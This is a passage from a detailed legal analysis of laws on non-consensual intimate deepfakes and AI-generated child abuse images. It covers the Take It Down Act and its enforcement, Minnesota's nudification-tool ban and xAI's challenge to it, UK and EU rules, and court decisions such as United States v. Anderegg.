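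If the woman's account is private and the man guesses her password to get the photograph, he commits the same crime as Collins, even though the photograph shows her in a winter coat. The charge would be the same if he had never used it to make a fake nude. If she has accepted him as a follower, he is allowed to see the photograph and commits no crime by accessing it.

The Wiretap Act fails sooner, because the man acquired no communication. A cloned voice comes closer to being covered, because it involves speech. But software can learn a voice from videos that the speaker posted, and the new sentences are not the contents of anything she said. A swindler might instead phone her and record the call to get a sample. Because he is a party to the call, the consent exception would normally protect him, but not if he records in order to commit fraud. In that case the Wiretap Act could cover the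 recording, but it would not cover the clone. It also would not cover a swindler who took the sample from her podcast.

### The charges that remain

*Pornographic Deepfakes* (Delfino, 2019) illustrates the problem with a story. Othello takes ordinary photographs of Desdemona while they are a couple. After they break up, he puts her face into a pornographic video and uploads it to several sites with her contact details. The police tell her that he has broken no law. Delfino found that no federal criminal statute expressly covered deepfakes at the time, though prosecutors might try charges such as cyberstalking or criminal threats.

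The police in the story may have given up too easily. Federal cyberstalking law requires an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, and conduct that either causes reasonable fear of serious injury or causes, or would be expected to cause, substantial emotional distress. The pictures need not be genuine. But the law also requires a "course of conduct", meaning at least two acts with a continuing purpose. Othello's several uploads, made in revenge and with her contact details attached, arguably qualify. A single upload does not, and neither does a collection of fakes that a stranger makes for his own amusement, with no wish to distress anyone.

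Of the older charges, extortion fits fake images best. Federal law forbids sending an interstate threat to damage someone's reputation with intent to extort money or something else of value. A convincing fake supports that threat as well as a real photograph would. The prosecutor needs to show a demand, so the charge doesn't cover someone who only posts the picture.

Most of Moore's sentence was for aggravated identity theft, which means using someone's "means of identification", such as a name or a voice print, during one of a list of other felonies. The list includes computer fraud and wire fraud but not stalking. Someone who makes a synthetic nude without hacking has usually committed no listed felony. But someone who clones a woman's voice to trick her father into sending money has committed wire fraud, so prosecutors can add the identity theft charge.

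These are all criminal charges, which victims cannot bring themselves. Kocsis (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallowfakes, and the Need for a Private Right of Action*, argued that most jurisdictions left victims with little or no recourse and that any federal deepfake law should let them sue.

### Three pictures of one woman

Suppose three nude pictures of the same woman appear on one website, all without her consent. The first is a selfie that a hacker stole from her account. The second is a photograph that a former partner took with her agreement and later posted. The third is a fake that a stranger made from her public profile photo, though a viewer might not be able to tell which picture is fake. The table shows how federal law applied to each picture before Congress wrote rules for such images. Her copyright claim is weaker for the former partner's photograph than for the fake, because the former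 partner took that photograph and she may have taken the profile photo herself.

| Picture | Copyright notice | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Wiretap Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie that a hacker stole from her account | Works. She took the picture, so she owns the copyright. | Works against the hacker and anyone who hired him. Fails against a stranger who merely reposts the picture. | Fails. The hacker copied a stored file and caught no message in transit. |
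| Photograph that a former partner took | Fails, unless he assigns her the copyright. | Fails if the picture was always on his own phone. Works if he broke into her account for it. | Fails. A still photograph contains no conversation. A video with sound might, but he could usually consent to recording his own conversation. |
| Synthetic nude that a stranger made from her public profile photo | Works only if she took the profile photo and the fake keeps enough of it. | Fails. The page was open to everyone, and the nude was never in her account. | Fails. There was no communication to intercept. |

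## The Take It Down Act and bans on tools that undress people

With the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the U.S. Congress wrote a law specifically for non-consensual intimate images. The Act makes publishing such an image a federal crime, and that part has applied since President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. It also requires online platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule that took effect on May 19, 2026, after Congress gave platforms a year to prepare. Before then, a woman who found a hacked selfie, a former partner's photograph of her and a synthetic nude on the same website needed a different law for each picture, and for some of them no law worked. She can now send the website the same kind of request for all three.

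The case behind the Act had none of the elements that hacking and wiretap laws require. In October 2023, high school students ran public photos from two classmates' social media profiles through undressing apps (Miers, 2025, *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*). The victims' families later called for federal action at a hearing.

### The crime of publishing a forgery

The Act's term for a synthetic intimate image is "digital forgery." The person shown must be identifiable, whether by her face or by something like a birthmark. The image can come from AI or from "any other computer-generated or technological means," so the definition covers a face pasted on in Photoshop as well as the output of an undressing app. A reasonable person, viewing the image as a whole, must also be unable to tell it from an authentic picture of her. This test excludes cartoons and clumsy collages. It arguably also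 excludes a convincing fake with "made with AI" printed across it, even though that image may humiliate the woman just as much.

The Take It Down Act uses the definition of "intimate" from a 2022 federal statute, which covers sexual conduct and exposed genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples. A fake that puts a woman in a bikini usually doesn't qualify, so the definition excludes many of the pictures that people made in the winter of 2025–26 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

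To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that he knowingly published it online and that she had not consented. They must also prove that she had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, that it is not a matter of public concern, and that he meant to harm her or did harm her. Psychological harm is enough. A stranger who makes fakes for his own amusement and uploads one therefore commits this crime if the post harms the woman, even though the cyberstalking law does not cover him.

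The offense for authentic pictures differs in one element. Instead of lack of consent, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the woman had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the picture was taken or obtained. Under the Act, agreeing to the making of a picture or sending it to someone does not count as consent to its publication, so Hunter Moore's theory that a nude selfie is a gift to the recipient would be no defense.

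When a picture shows someone under 18, prosecutors must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to sexually arouse anyone. They don't have to prove anything about consent, public concern or actual harm. The offense excludes images that already count as child pornography or obscene depictions of child abuse, which carry much heavier sentences. It therefore matters mainly for nudes that don't meet those definitions, such as one a classmate posts to humiliate someone.

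Publishing a forgery carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish one in order to coerce, extort or distress someone carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor. A convicted publisher must also pay restitution and forfeit any money earned from the images. The Act does not make it a crime to create a forgery and keep it.

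### A removal request and a DMCA notice

The removal rules apply to any public website or app that mainly provides a forum for user-generated content, and to any that regularly publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images as part of its business. Congress exempted internet access providers, email, and sites that choose most of their own content, such as a newspaper with a comments section, but not private messaging. A search engine doesn't obviously fit the definition, so a woman who wants a link removed from search results may still have to rely on the search company's policy or copyright law.

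The Take It Down Act requires services to remove reported content, whereas a service that ignores a DMCA notice only risks losing its protection from damages. Most details of the two procedures also differ.

| | DMCA notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | The copyright owner or her agent | The person in the picture or her agent |
| What the sender states | A good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and, under penalty of perjury, that she may act for the owner | A good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, with no oath |
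| Time allowed | No fixed deadline | 48 hours |
| Other copies | The service removes the copies she lists | The platform must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| The poster's reply | A counter-notice, after which the service restores the picture unless she sues | No procedure |
| Penalty for a false claim | Damages and legal fees for a knowing misrepresentation | None in the Act |
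| Who can act against a service that refuses | The copyright owner, by suing | The Federal Trade Commission |

The most important change for a victim is that she can now request removal no matter who took the picture, or whether anyone did. She also reveals less about herself. The Act requires a signature and enough information for the platform to contact her, which an email address might satisfy, and it does not require the platform to tell the poster anything. Platforms must also look for identical copies, so she does not have to report every repost separately, although a cropped or recompressed version may not count as identical.

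The Take It Down Act is weak on enforcement because it gives a victim no right to sue a platform that ignores her removal request. A 2022 statute lets a person sue someone who disclosed an authentic intimate picture of her. A 2024 bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would have given victims of synthetic images a similar right, but Congress did not pass it.

The Act gives the person who posted the picture no way to answer a mistaken request or to recover damages from a sender who lied. The platform is not liable for removing a picture in good faith when the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, even if the publication turns out to have been lawful. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that the short deadline, the threat of large fines and this protection create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worried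 most about false reports against trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech. Trump had told Congress that he meant to use the law for himself. Miers accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship."

A valid request has to concern an intimate picture of an identifiable person. If a politician used the Act against an unflattering photograph of himself in a suit, a moderator could easily see that the request was invalid. This requirement somewhat limits the damage from invalid requests, but it doesn't protect consensual pornography from wrongful removal, because a moderator cannot tell from a picture whether the person consented.

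The removal rules also lack the criminal offense's exception for matters of public concern. If a user posted something like Gawker's clip of Hulk Hogan to a video site today, the site would have to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request from Hogan's representative, even if a court again found it a matter of public concern and posting it was not a crime. A court may have to decide whether the First Amendment permits that.

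### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. A platform's failure to reasonably comply legally counts as breaking a trade rule, and the FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Congress also extended the agency's authority under the act to nonprofits, which the FTC normally cannot regulate.

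The FTC intends to enforce the Act "vigorously," according to American Legal Blogger's *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026). Its chair wrote to the chief executives of twelve companies the week before the removal duty began. On May 20, the day after it began, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, perhaps the same twelve. The agency opened a complaint site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, and in September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells victims to use the site if 48 hours pass without a removal or a response. It also scheduled an event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), for December. Pfefferkorn predicted that enforcement would be politically uneven, with companies close to the administration, especially X, facing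 few consequences. No public case against a platform appears to have followed, so her prediction can't yet be judged.

Indicator's reporters checked the reporting menus and online forms of 16 platforms three times between May 12 and May 19, 2026, to see whether people could report synthetic intimate images. By the deadline, they had found some way to do so on every platform except Apple's App Store, where the most specific option in the menu for reporting an app was "pornography." Apple did not answer their questions.

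Some of the forms were hard to find or use. Bluesky put its option under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account, which a victim may not have. Snapchat's app had no option for deepfakes. Instagram's detailed form sat behind a small note at the bottom of the screen. A review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services can also push the official forms down in web search results.

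Indicator did not send any requests, so its check shows that forms exist but not whether they work. X already had a form for non-consensual nudity in 2024, but the Michigan researchers' reports through it achieved nothing. By May 2026, X's menu had an entry that named the Take It Down Act. Repeating the Michigan audit with that entry would show what difference the legal duty makes.

The Justice Department has been more active than the FTC. James Strahler, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under the Act. According to the Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had "more than 24 AI platforms" and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He called and texted one woman and her mother 31 times in nine days, including threats of sexual assault and fakes of the woman with male relatives. Court Watch's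 *The Rabbit Hole* quotes a message giving a woman an hour to send a nude picture before pictures went to her friends, family and co-workers. He posted more than 700 images, some of children, to a website devoted to child sexual abuse.

On September 8, 2026, Strahler received a 15-year sentence, as Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. He had pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. The forgery charge could account for at most three of the 15 years. The rest came from older statutes, so prosecutors could have imprisoned him for a long time without the Act. Ohio had no deepfake law of its own.

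A better test is the case against Cornelius Shannon of New Jersey and Arturo Hernandez of Texas, whose arrests the Department of Justice announced in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Prosecutors allege that Shannon posted at least 360 albums of fakes showing about 90 women, and that the albums drew millions of views. Hernandez allegedly posted about 113 albums showing about 50 women, in which ordinary pictures morphed into nude or sexual ones. The victims included actresses, politicians and women with no public profile. The complaints describe no hacking, threats or demands for money, so most of the older federal charges would have been hard to bring. Prosecutors counted only albums posted since May 19, 2025, because the Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were lawful when they did them. Each man faces up to two years in prison and is presumed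 innocent.

The Act has also helped investigators shut down a website. In June 2026, federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of celebrities, politicians and royalty. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared their evidence with France, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first domain seizure under the Act. To sign the warrant, a federal judge had to find probable cause that the sites were being used to commit the new crime. Before the Act became law in May 2025, a judge would have had much weaker grounds for approving the seizure of a site that published only fakes of adults.

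Prosecutors also still use laws written for other purposes. In the same month, the Department of Justice announced a cyberstalking case in Georgia (*New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge after posting AI-generated nude images*, 2026). Cyberstalking carries up to five years in prison, more than twice the Act's maximum when the victim is an adult, so it is often the stronger charge when there has been a campaign of harassment.

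### What happened to the market

The deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed on May 5, 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. It said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the bill was the reason. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton, found that people posted more deepfakes elsewhere after the two events.

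Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and on two sites they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. On each site they compared the sections for deepfakes with sections for other kinds of pornography. To separate the effect of the House vote and the closure from the general growth of the sites, they combined the other sections into a weighted average that had followed the deepfake section closely before the vote. This "synthetic control" is an estimate of what would have happened to the deepfake section without the vote and the closure.

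Website A's deepfake section then received about 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and about 111 more newly active contributors. On Website B, the category for AI-generated images gained about 103 posts a week, while the categories for fakes and celebrities did not change significantly. The 4chan board where users request sexual images gained about 3,294 posts. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts on that board, and 86.1% asked for a synthetic sexual image of a real person. The posters often described the person as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

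To check whether these gaps were due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the events had targeted that section instead. On Website A, none of the 26 comparison sections diverged from its control as sharply as the deepfake section did. The 4chan result also ranked first, but among only ten sections, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.1, however large the effect.

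The growth looks too large to come only from MrDeepfakes users moving to other sites. MrDeepfakes had collected 48,734 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week on average, and Website A alone gained several times as many. Posts on the two sites are not strictly comparable, and MrDeepfakes was probably busier at the end than at the start, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap.

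The study is weaker as evidence about the Act itself. The vote and the closure came a week apart, and the study's design cannot separate their effects. On Website A the rise began before either of them, in March 2025, around the time Britain's Online Safety Act began requiring risk assessments from websites. Moving the start date back to March left the estimate almost unchanged, at about 763 extra posts a week. 4chan was offline for most of the second half of April after an incident, which makes its numbers harder to interpret. The data also end in September 2025, eight months before the 48-hour duty began and before any court had convicted anyone under the Act, so they cover a period when offenders had heard about the law but had little reason to fear it.

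*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025, and found much the same attitude. Many users knew about the laws and were unconcerned.

They also recorded how people get the tools and skills to make these images. On 4chan, users shared 156 small add-on files that adapt an image-generating model to a particular person, covering 141 female celebrities. Making such a file can take as few as 20 pictures of the person. On Reddit, users shared links to 54 paid undressing apps. The researchers also identified a group they call "educators," who post tutorials, answer questions and help beginners fix their software. Educators were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. Someone who writes a tutorial or uploads an add-on file has not published a forgery, so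 the Take It Down Act applies only if prosecutors can show that the person knowingly helped someone else publish one.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, by researchers at Brown University, maps this supply chain more broadly. It sorts the technologies involved into eleven kinds, including training datasets, models and apps, the search engines, app stores and advertising networks through which people find them, and the hosting companies and payment processors that support them. The researchers compared this map with federal law and 63 state laws. The federal removal duty applies to the sites where images appear. Several states punish "creating" such an image without making clear whether the creator is the user, the app's operator or the model's developer.

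Pressure on suppliers can work, at least for one site or one service. MrDeepfakes closed because it lost a single provider. Medeiros and colleagues also cite Civitai, a popular library of image models, as evidence that a host can measurably reduce the supply by restricting models of real people. Some officials have put pressure on suppliers with laws written for other purposes. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing sites under California's unfair competition law, which was written to police business practices.

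### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota has gone further with a law aimed at the tools themselves, House File 1606, which took effect on August 1, 2026. It bans technology that generates an image with a realistic "intimate part" that was not in the original, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The state can fine a company $500,000 per violation. A violation depends on what the tool produces for a user, so the state can act before anyone publishes the picture and without showing that it harmed the woman in it.

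xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad. Under the First Amendment, a court can strike down a whole statute if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech that the state may ban.

Masnick (2026), the editor of Techdirt, agrees with xAI, though he writes that people should shun Grok as well as undressing apps and those who use them. He calls the Minnesota law "ridiculously overbroad" and badly drafted, and argues that an unconstitutional ban does nothing to build the social norms that would discourage such apps. The Take It Down Act is easier to defend because its crime requires a published image, a lack of consent and harm, and it exempts matters of public concern. A rule for tools applies before any of those facts exist.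 Someone arguing overbreadth would naturally cite pictures that a person has made of herself, or an actor who agrees to a digitally altered nude scene.

Minnesota replies that its law is narrowly tailored to curb non-consensual sexual images made with AI, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban* (2026). There is also a practical argument for the law. A user can send a generated picture to a whole school in minutes, and a removal request comes after other pupils have seen it, so only a rule for the tool applies before the harm is done. But American courts have been skeptical of new laws against synthetic media and have struck down some state limits on election deepfakes.

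Judge Donovan Frank has not yet decided between these arguments. On July 31 he refused to temporarily block the law because xAI had asked him to only three days before it took effect, nearly three months after the governor signed it. On September 4 he refused a preliminary injunction, mainly for the same reason. He also found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

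His opinion suggests some sympathy for the legislature. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes his remark that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" against an "undisputed harm." But he called the constitutional issues complex and promised to examine them fully. xAI appealed the same day. The state's motion to dismiss the lawsuit was still pending, and Minnesota can enforce the ban in the meantime.

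xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid fines. For the ban's supporters that is evidence that it works, since a large company would rather withdraw a feature than pay. For its critics it is the overbreadth problem in practice, because Minnesotans might lose lawful uses of the same feature. The operators of small undressing apps, who often hide their identities and work from abroad, have less reason to care about a fine from Minnesota.

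### Britain and the European Union

Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to make a synthetic intimate image of an adult without her consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created this offense and another of asking someone else to make such an image. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant made the image intentionally, that the woman did not consent, and that he had no reasonable belief that she did. They need not prove that he showed it to anyone or wished her harm. A man who runs a colleague's photograph through an undressing app and keeps the result on his phone commits a crime in London, but the Take It Down Act would not make this a crime in New York. British law also treats a picture of someone in her underwear as intimate. Sharing a fake without consent has been an offense since January 2024, under the Online Safety Act 2023.

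Laws against generating these images are hard to enforce because only the maker may know that a private fake exists. Medeiros and colleagues add that such laws don't deter the people who supply the tools. The British government accepted that point in December 2025, when it announced a ban on undressing tools, and then included the ban in its Crime and Policing Bill.

In November 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined the operator of an undressing site £50,000 under the Online Safety Act because the site did not check that its visitors were adults. An undressing site that verified its visitors' ages would have avoided that fine.

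A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce a sexual deepfake and then make it public without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Like the Take It Down Act, it does not criminalize creating a deepfake privately. The EU is also adding undressing tools to the practices that its AI Act prohibits. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to this in May 2026, as part of a wider package of amendments, and the ban is due to apply from December 2026. Fines for prohibited practices run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company the size of xAI, that is a more serious threat than a single $500,000 fine from Minnesota, though Minnesota can impose one for every violation.

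## Laws against child abuse images when no child was photographed

The Take It Down Act leaves sexual images of children mostly to older federal laws, which Congress wrote when a picture of a child being abused almost always meant that somebody had abused a child. Those laws call such pictures "child pornography," but many courts now prefer "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) because a real picture records a crime.

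An image generator can produce a realistic abuse image of a child who does not exist. Whether someone in the United States can go to prison over that image depends on a series of Supreme Court decisions that began in 1969, and on whether the person made, sent, received or only kept it.

### Why the law came to depend on a real child

For a long time American states could ban sexual pictures only if they were obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a jury can find a work obscene only if the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, shameful or morbid) interest in sex by local community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

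In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children without meeting the obscenity test. Paul Ferber had sold two films to an undercover police officer, and New York's highest court had overturned his conviction because the state's law also covered material that was not obscene. The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that making the films abuses a child, that circulating this permanent record prolongs the injury, and that sales give people a reason to make more. It also thought the images had almost no value as speech. Most of this reasoning concerns the child being filmed, which is why the exception later came to depend on the use of a real child.

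Obscenity law had its own limit, a right to possess obscene material at home. Police searching Robert Stanley's home in Georgia for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film, and a jury convicted him of possessing them. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state has "no business" dictating what people read or watch in their own homes. Later rulings kept the right narrow. It does not cover selling obscene material, or importing it or carrying it across state lines even for private use.

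In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court held that Stanley's right did not cover a man who kept four sexual photographs of adolescents at home. Georgia had been trying to protect Stanley's mind from his films, whereas Ohio was trying to protect the children in the photographs by destroying the market for such pictures. After the decision, people could still keep obscene pictures of adults at home, but states could ban them from keeping sexual pictures of real children. The Court had no reason to consider obscene pictures that appeared to show a child but involved no real one.

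### Congress tries twice

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaged in sexual conduct, including images generated by computer. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It held that the reasoning in *Ferber* depended on how the images were made, and so did not extend to images made without children. The government also could not defend the provision as an obscenity law, because it did not require the images to be obscene and could have applied to a film of *Romeo and Juliet*.

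Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act. One part redefined child pornography to include computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, but gave defendants a complete defense if they could show that no actual minor was used. This compromise rested on a Senate committee's belief that wholly artificial images would remain "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future, so almost every realistic picture that prosecutors encountered would still show a real child. Eddie Seaton's lawyers quote the committee's report in Hall and Carpenter (2026), *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*.

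The other part created a new offense, section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It covers any obscene visual depiction, including a drawing or a sculpture, of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The minor need not exist. Making, distributing or receiving such an image carries between five and 20 years in prison, the same range as for distributing or receiving real child pornography.

Section 1466A requires prosecutors to prove that an image is obscene, instead of proving that it shows a real child. That is usually easy with realistic images, since few jurors would hesitate to find them obscene. But because the law depends on obscenity, it is also subject to the protection that *Stanley* gives to obscene material at home.

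### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user for sending what looked like AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, and allege that he made hundreds of such images on his laptop with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run privately. According to the opinion in the case, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government concedes that the images do not depict an actual child and cannot be linked to one.

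When the Justice Department announced Anderegg's arrest in May 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM." The indictment more cautiously treated the images as obscenity, charging him with producing, distributing and possessing them and with transferring them to a minor under 16.

Anderegg asked the trial court to dismiss the charges. In February 2025 Chief Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession count, because *Stanley* protected what Anderegg kept at home, and let the other three stand. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit (the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin) unanimously upheld the dismissal.

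The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce. Prosecutors planned to prove that link by showing that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The court replied that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Such a requirement mainly gives Congress the power to legislate, and the government had conceded that the possession count rested only on what Anderegg had in his home. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material showing adults. The court found that the ruling had depended on the films being in a home, not on their content.

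That left the possibility of an exception like the one in *Osborne*. The government offered four justifications, and the court found that the Supreme Court had already rejected each of them in 2002:

- Offenders may use synthetic images to groom children. The Seventh Circuit accepted that abusers do use obscene images this way, but the Supreme Court had held that the government cannot ban speech because it might contribute to a crime at some indefinite time.
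- The images may make sex with children seem normal to the people who view them. The Supreme Court had required a much stronger and more direct connection to actual abuse.
- Banning the images would shrink the market for real ones. The Supreme Court had thought the opposite more likely, because few people would risk prison by abusing children if artificial pictures would do.
- Investigators can no longer tell real images from synthetic ones, so they may waste time looking for children who do not exist, and guilty people may escape by claiming that their pictures are artificial. The Supreme Court had held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

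Grouping these arguments with their 2002 answers makes the outcome look more settled than the judges thought it was. They had "some misgivings" about applying the old ruling to new technology, but lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court even when they doubt its ruling. They also noticed that the government had mostly repeated the arguments from its brief in *Free Speech Coalition*. The Supreme Court had left room for better evidence of a link between synthetic images and abuse, but the government brought none. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people convicted of possessing real child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offense. But that figure doesn't show that the pictures caused the conduct, and it concerns people who had sought out pictures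 of real children.

Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Joshua Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for guidance "if an appropriate case should arise." Lee recalled that two justices had foreseen the difficulty in 2002. Justice Thomas wrote then that if technology ever made the laws against real abuse images unenforceable, the government might have a compelling reason to regulate some lawful images as well. Lee wrote that, according to some experts, technology may have reached that point.

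The 2003 definition partly solves the problem of proof by leaving the defendant to show that no real child was involved. Courts might still reject this approach, because the 2002 majority saw "serious constitutional difficulties" in making defendants prove that their speech is lawful. It also doesn't help investigators who have to decide, before any trial, whether there is a child to rescue.

Commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, soon took up Lee's request. Lyons (2026) argued in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated abuse images at this scale. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. But as of early December 2026, neither side appears to have asked the Court to hear the case. The ordinary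 90-day deadline passed on November 23, although a justice can extend it and a request for rehearing restarts the 90 days.

Anderegg still faces the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images, and he has not been convicted. The ruling changes little for someone in his position, because anyone who generates and saves an image has produced it as well as possessed it, and production carries the heavier sentence. The ruling matters more when prosecutors find synthetic images on a computer but can't prove who made them or how they got there.

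It also raises the harder question of whether *Stanley* protects production. In 1969, making an obscene film required other people, and usually equipment and a laboratory, so the Court could protect the viewer without protecting the maker. Someone with an image generator on a laptop can make and view a picture alone in one room, and a defense lawyer can argue that *Stanley* should therefore cover both acts. Peterson did not agree that the production charge had to be dismissed, and the Seventh Circuit did not have to consider the issue.

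### Other convictions for obscene images

Most convictions under section 1466A have involved drawings. The Fourth Circuit upheld one in *United States v. Whorley* (2008), where the defendant had received obscene cartoons on a computer in a Virginia public employment office. *Stanley* did not protect him because the charge concerned material moving through interstate commerce, not material kept at home. In the same year, a federal judge in Iowa struck down a part of section 1466A that let prosecutors convict without meeting the full *Miller* test. The defendant in that case, a collector of Japanese comics named Christopher Handley, later pleaded guilty to other charges and was sentenced to six months in prison.

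Investigators found three anime drawings on the computer of Eddie Seaton, a police officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, along with about 300 deleted images of real children. A jury convicted him of receiving the drawings and possessing the other images, and the judge sentenced him to seven years for both. Seaton argued that the drawings showed no real child. The Eighth Circuit rejected the argument in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025) because the First Amendment does not protect obscene images "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children."

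Seaton and Anderegg are consistent, because Seaton was convicted of *receiving* the drawings, and there is no constitutional right to receive obscene material from someone else. But the combined result is odd, since a man can go to prison for downloading three cartoons but, at least in the Seventh Circuit, can't be punished for keeping hundreds of lifelike pictures on his laptop.

Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to take Seaton's case. They argue that nearly everyone will find a sexual depiction of a child offensive, so almost anything that the Court protected in 2002 can now be prosecuted as obscene. They have a point about crude pictures, but their argument is weaker for serious books and films, which *Miller* still protects. They conceded that the government may have an interest in prosecuting AI images because people may be unable to tell them from real ones, whereas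 nobody could mistake a cartoon for a child. In *Waiver*, Sauer (2026) told the Court that the government would not respond unless asked. The government often does this when it expects the justices to turn a case down.

Prosecutors have also used obscenity law against people who make AI images, including James Strahler, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act.

### When the picture began as a photograph of a real child

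The law is much stricter when someone alters an ordinary photograph of a real child. The 1996 law also banned images "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Nobody challenged that provision in 2002, and the Supreme Court left it alone, remarking that such images "implicate the interests of real children." It is still in force. Prosecutors need not prove that the image is obscene, and defendants cannot use the defense that no actual minor was used. Prosecutors must show that the child is recognizable, for example by her face or a birthmark, but they don't have to find out who she is.

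Appeals courts have upheld the provision, though not all for the same reason. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit held that the First Amendment doesn't protect altered images of a real child, since they injure the child's reputation and emotional well-being even if nobody touched her. The Eighth Circuit was less sure of this in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), so it applied the strictest constitutional test and found that the government's interest in protecting the child was strong enough to pass it. Mecham was convicted of possession, so someone who alters a photograph of a real child can't count on the protection that Anderegg received, even if he never shows the result to anyone.

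Parents can sue as well. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer who testified as an expert for defendants, altered stock photographs of two real children to show courts how hard it was to tell real images from fake ones. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit held that this purpose was no defense and upheld an award of $300,000 to the children's families.

The provision probably covers many, but not all, of the pictures that pupils make of their classmates with undressing apps. Federal law defines "sexually explicit conduct" to include a "lascivious" display of the genitals or pubic area, so some nude pictures don't meet the definition. The Take It Down Act's offense concerning minors covers publishing some of these pictures.

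### When real abuse images trained the model

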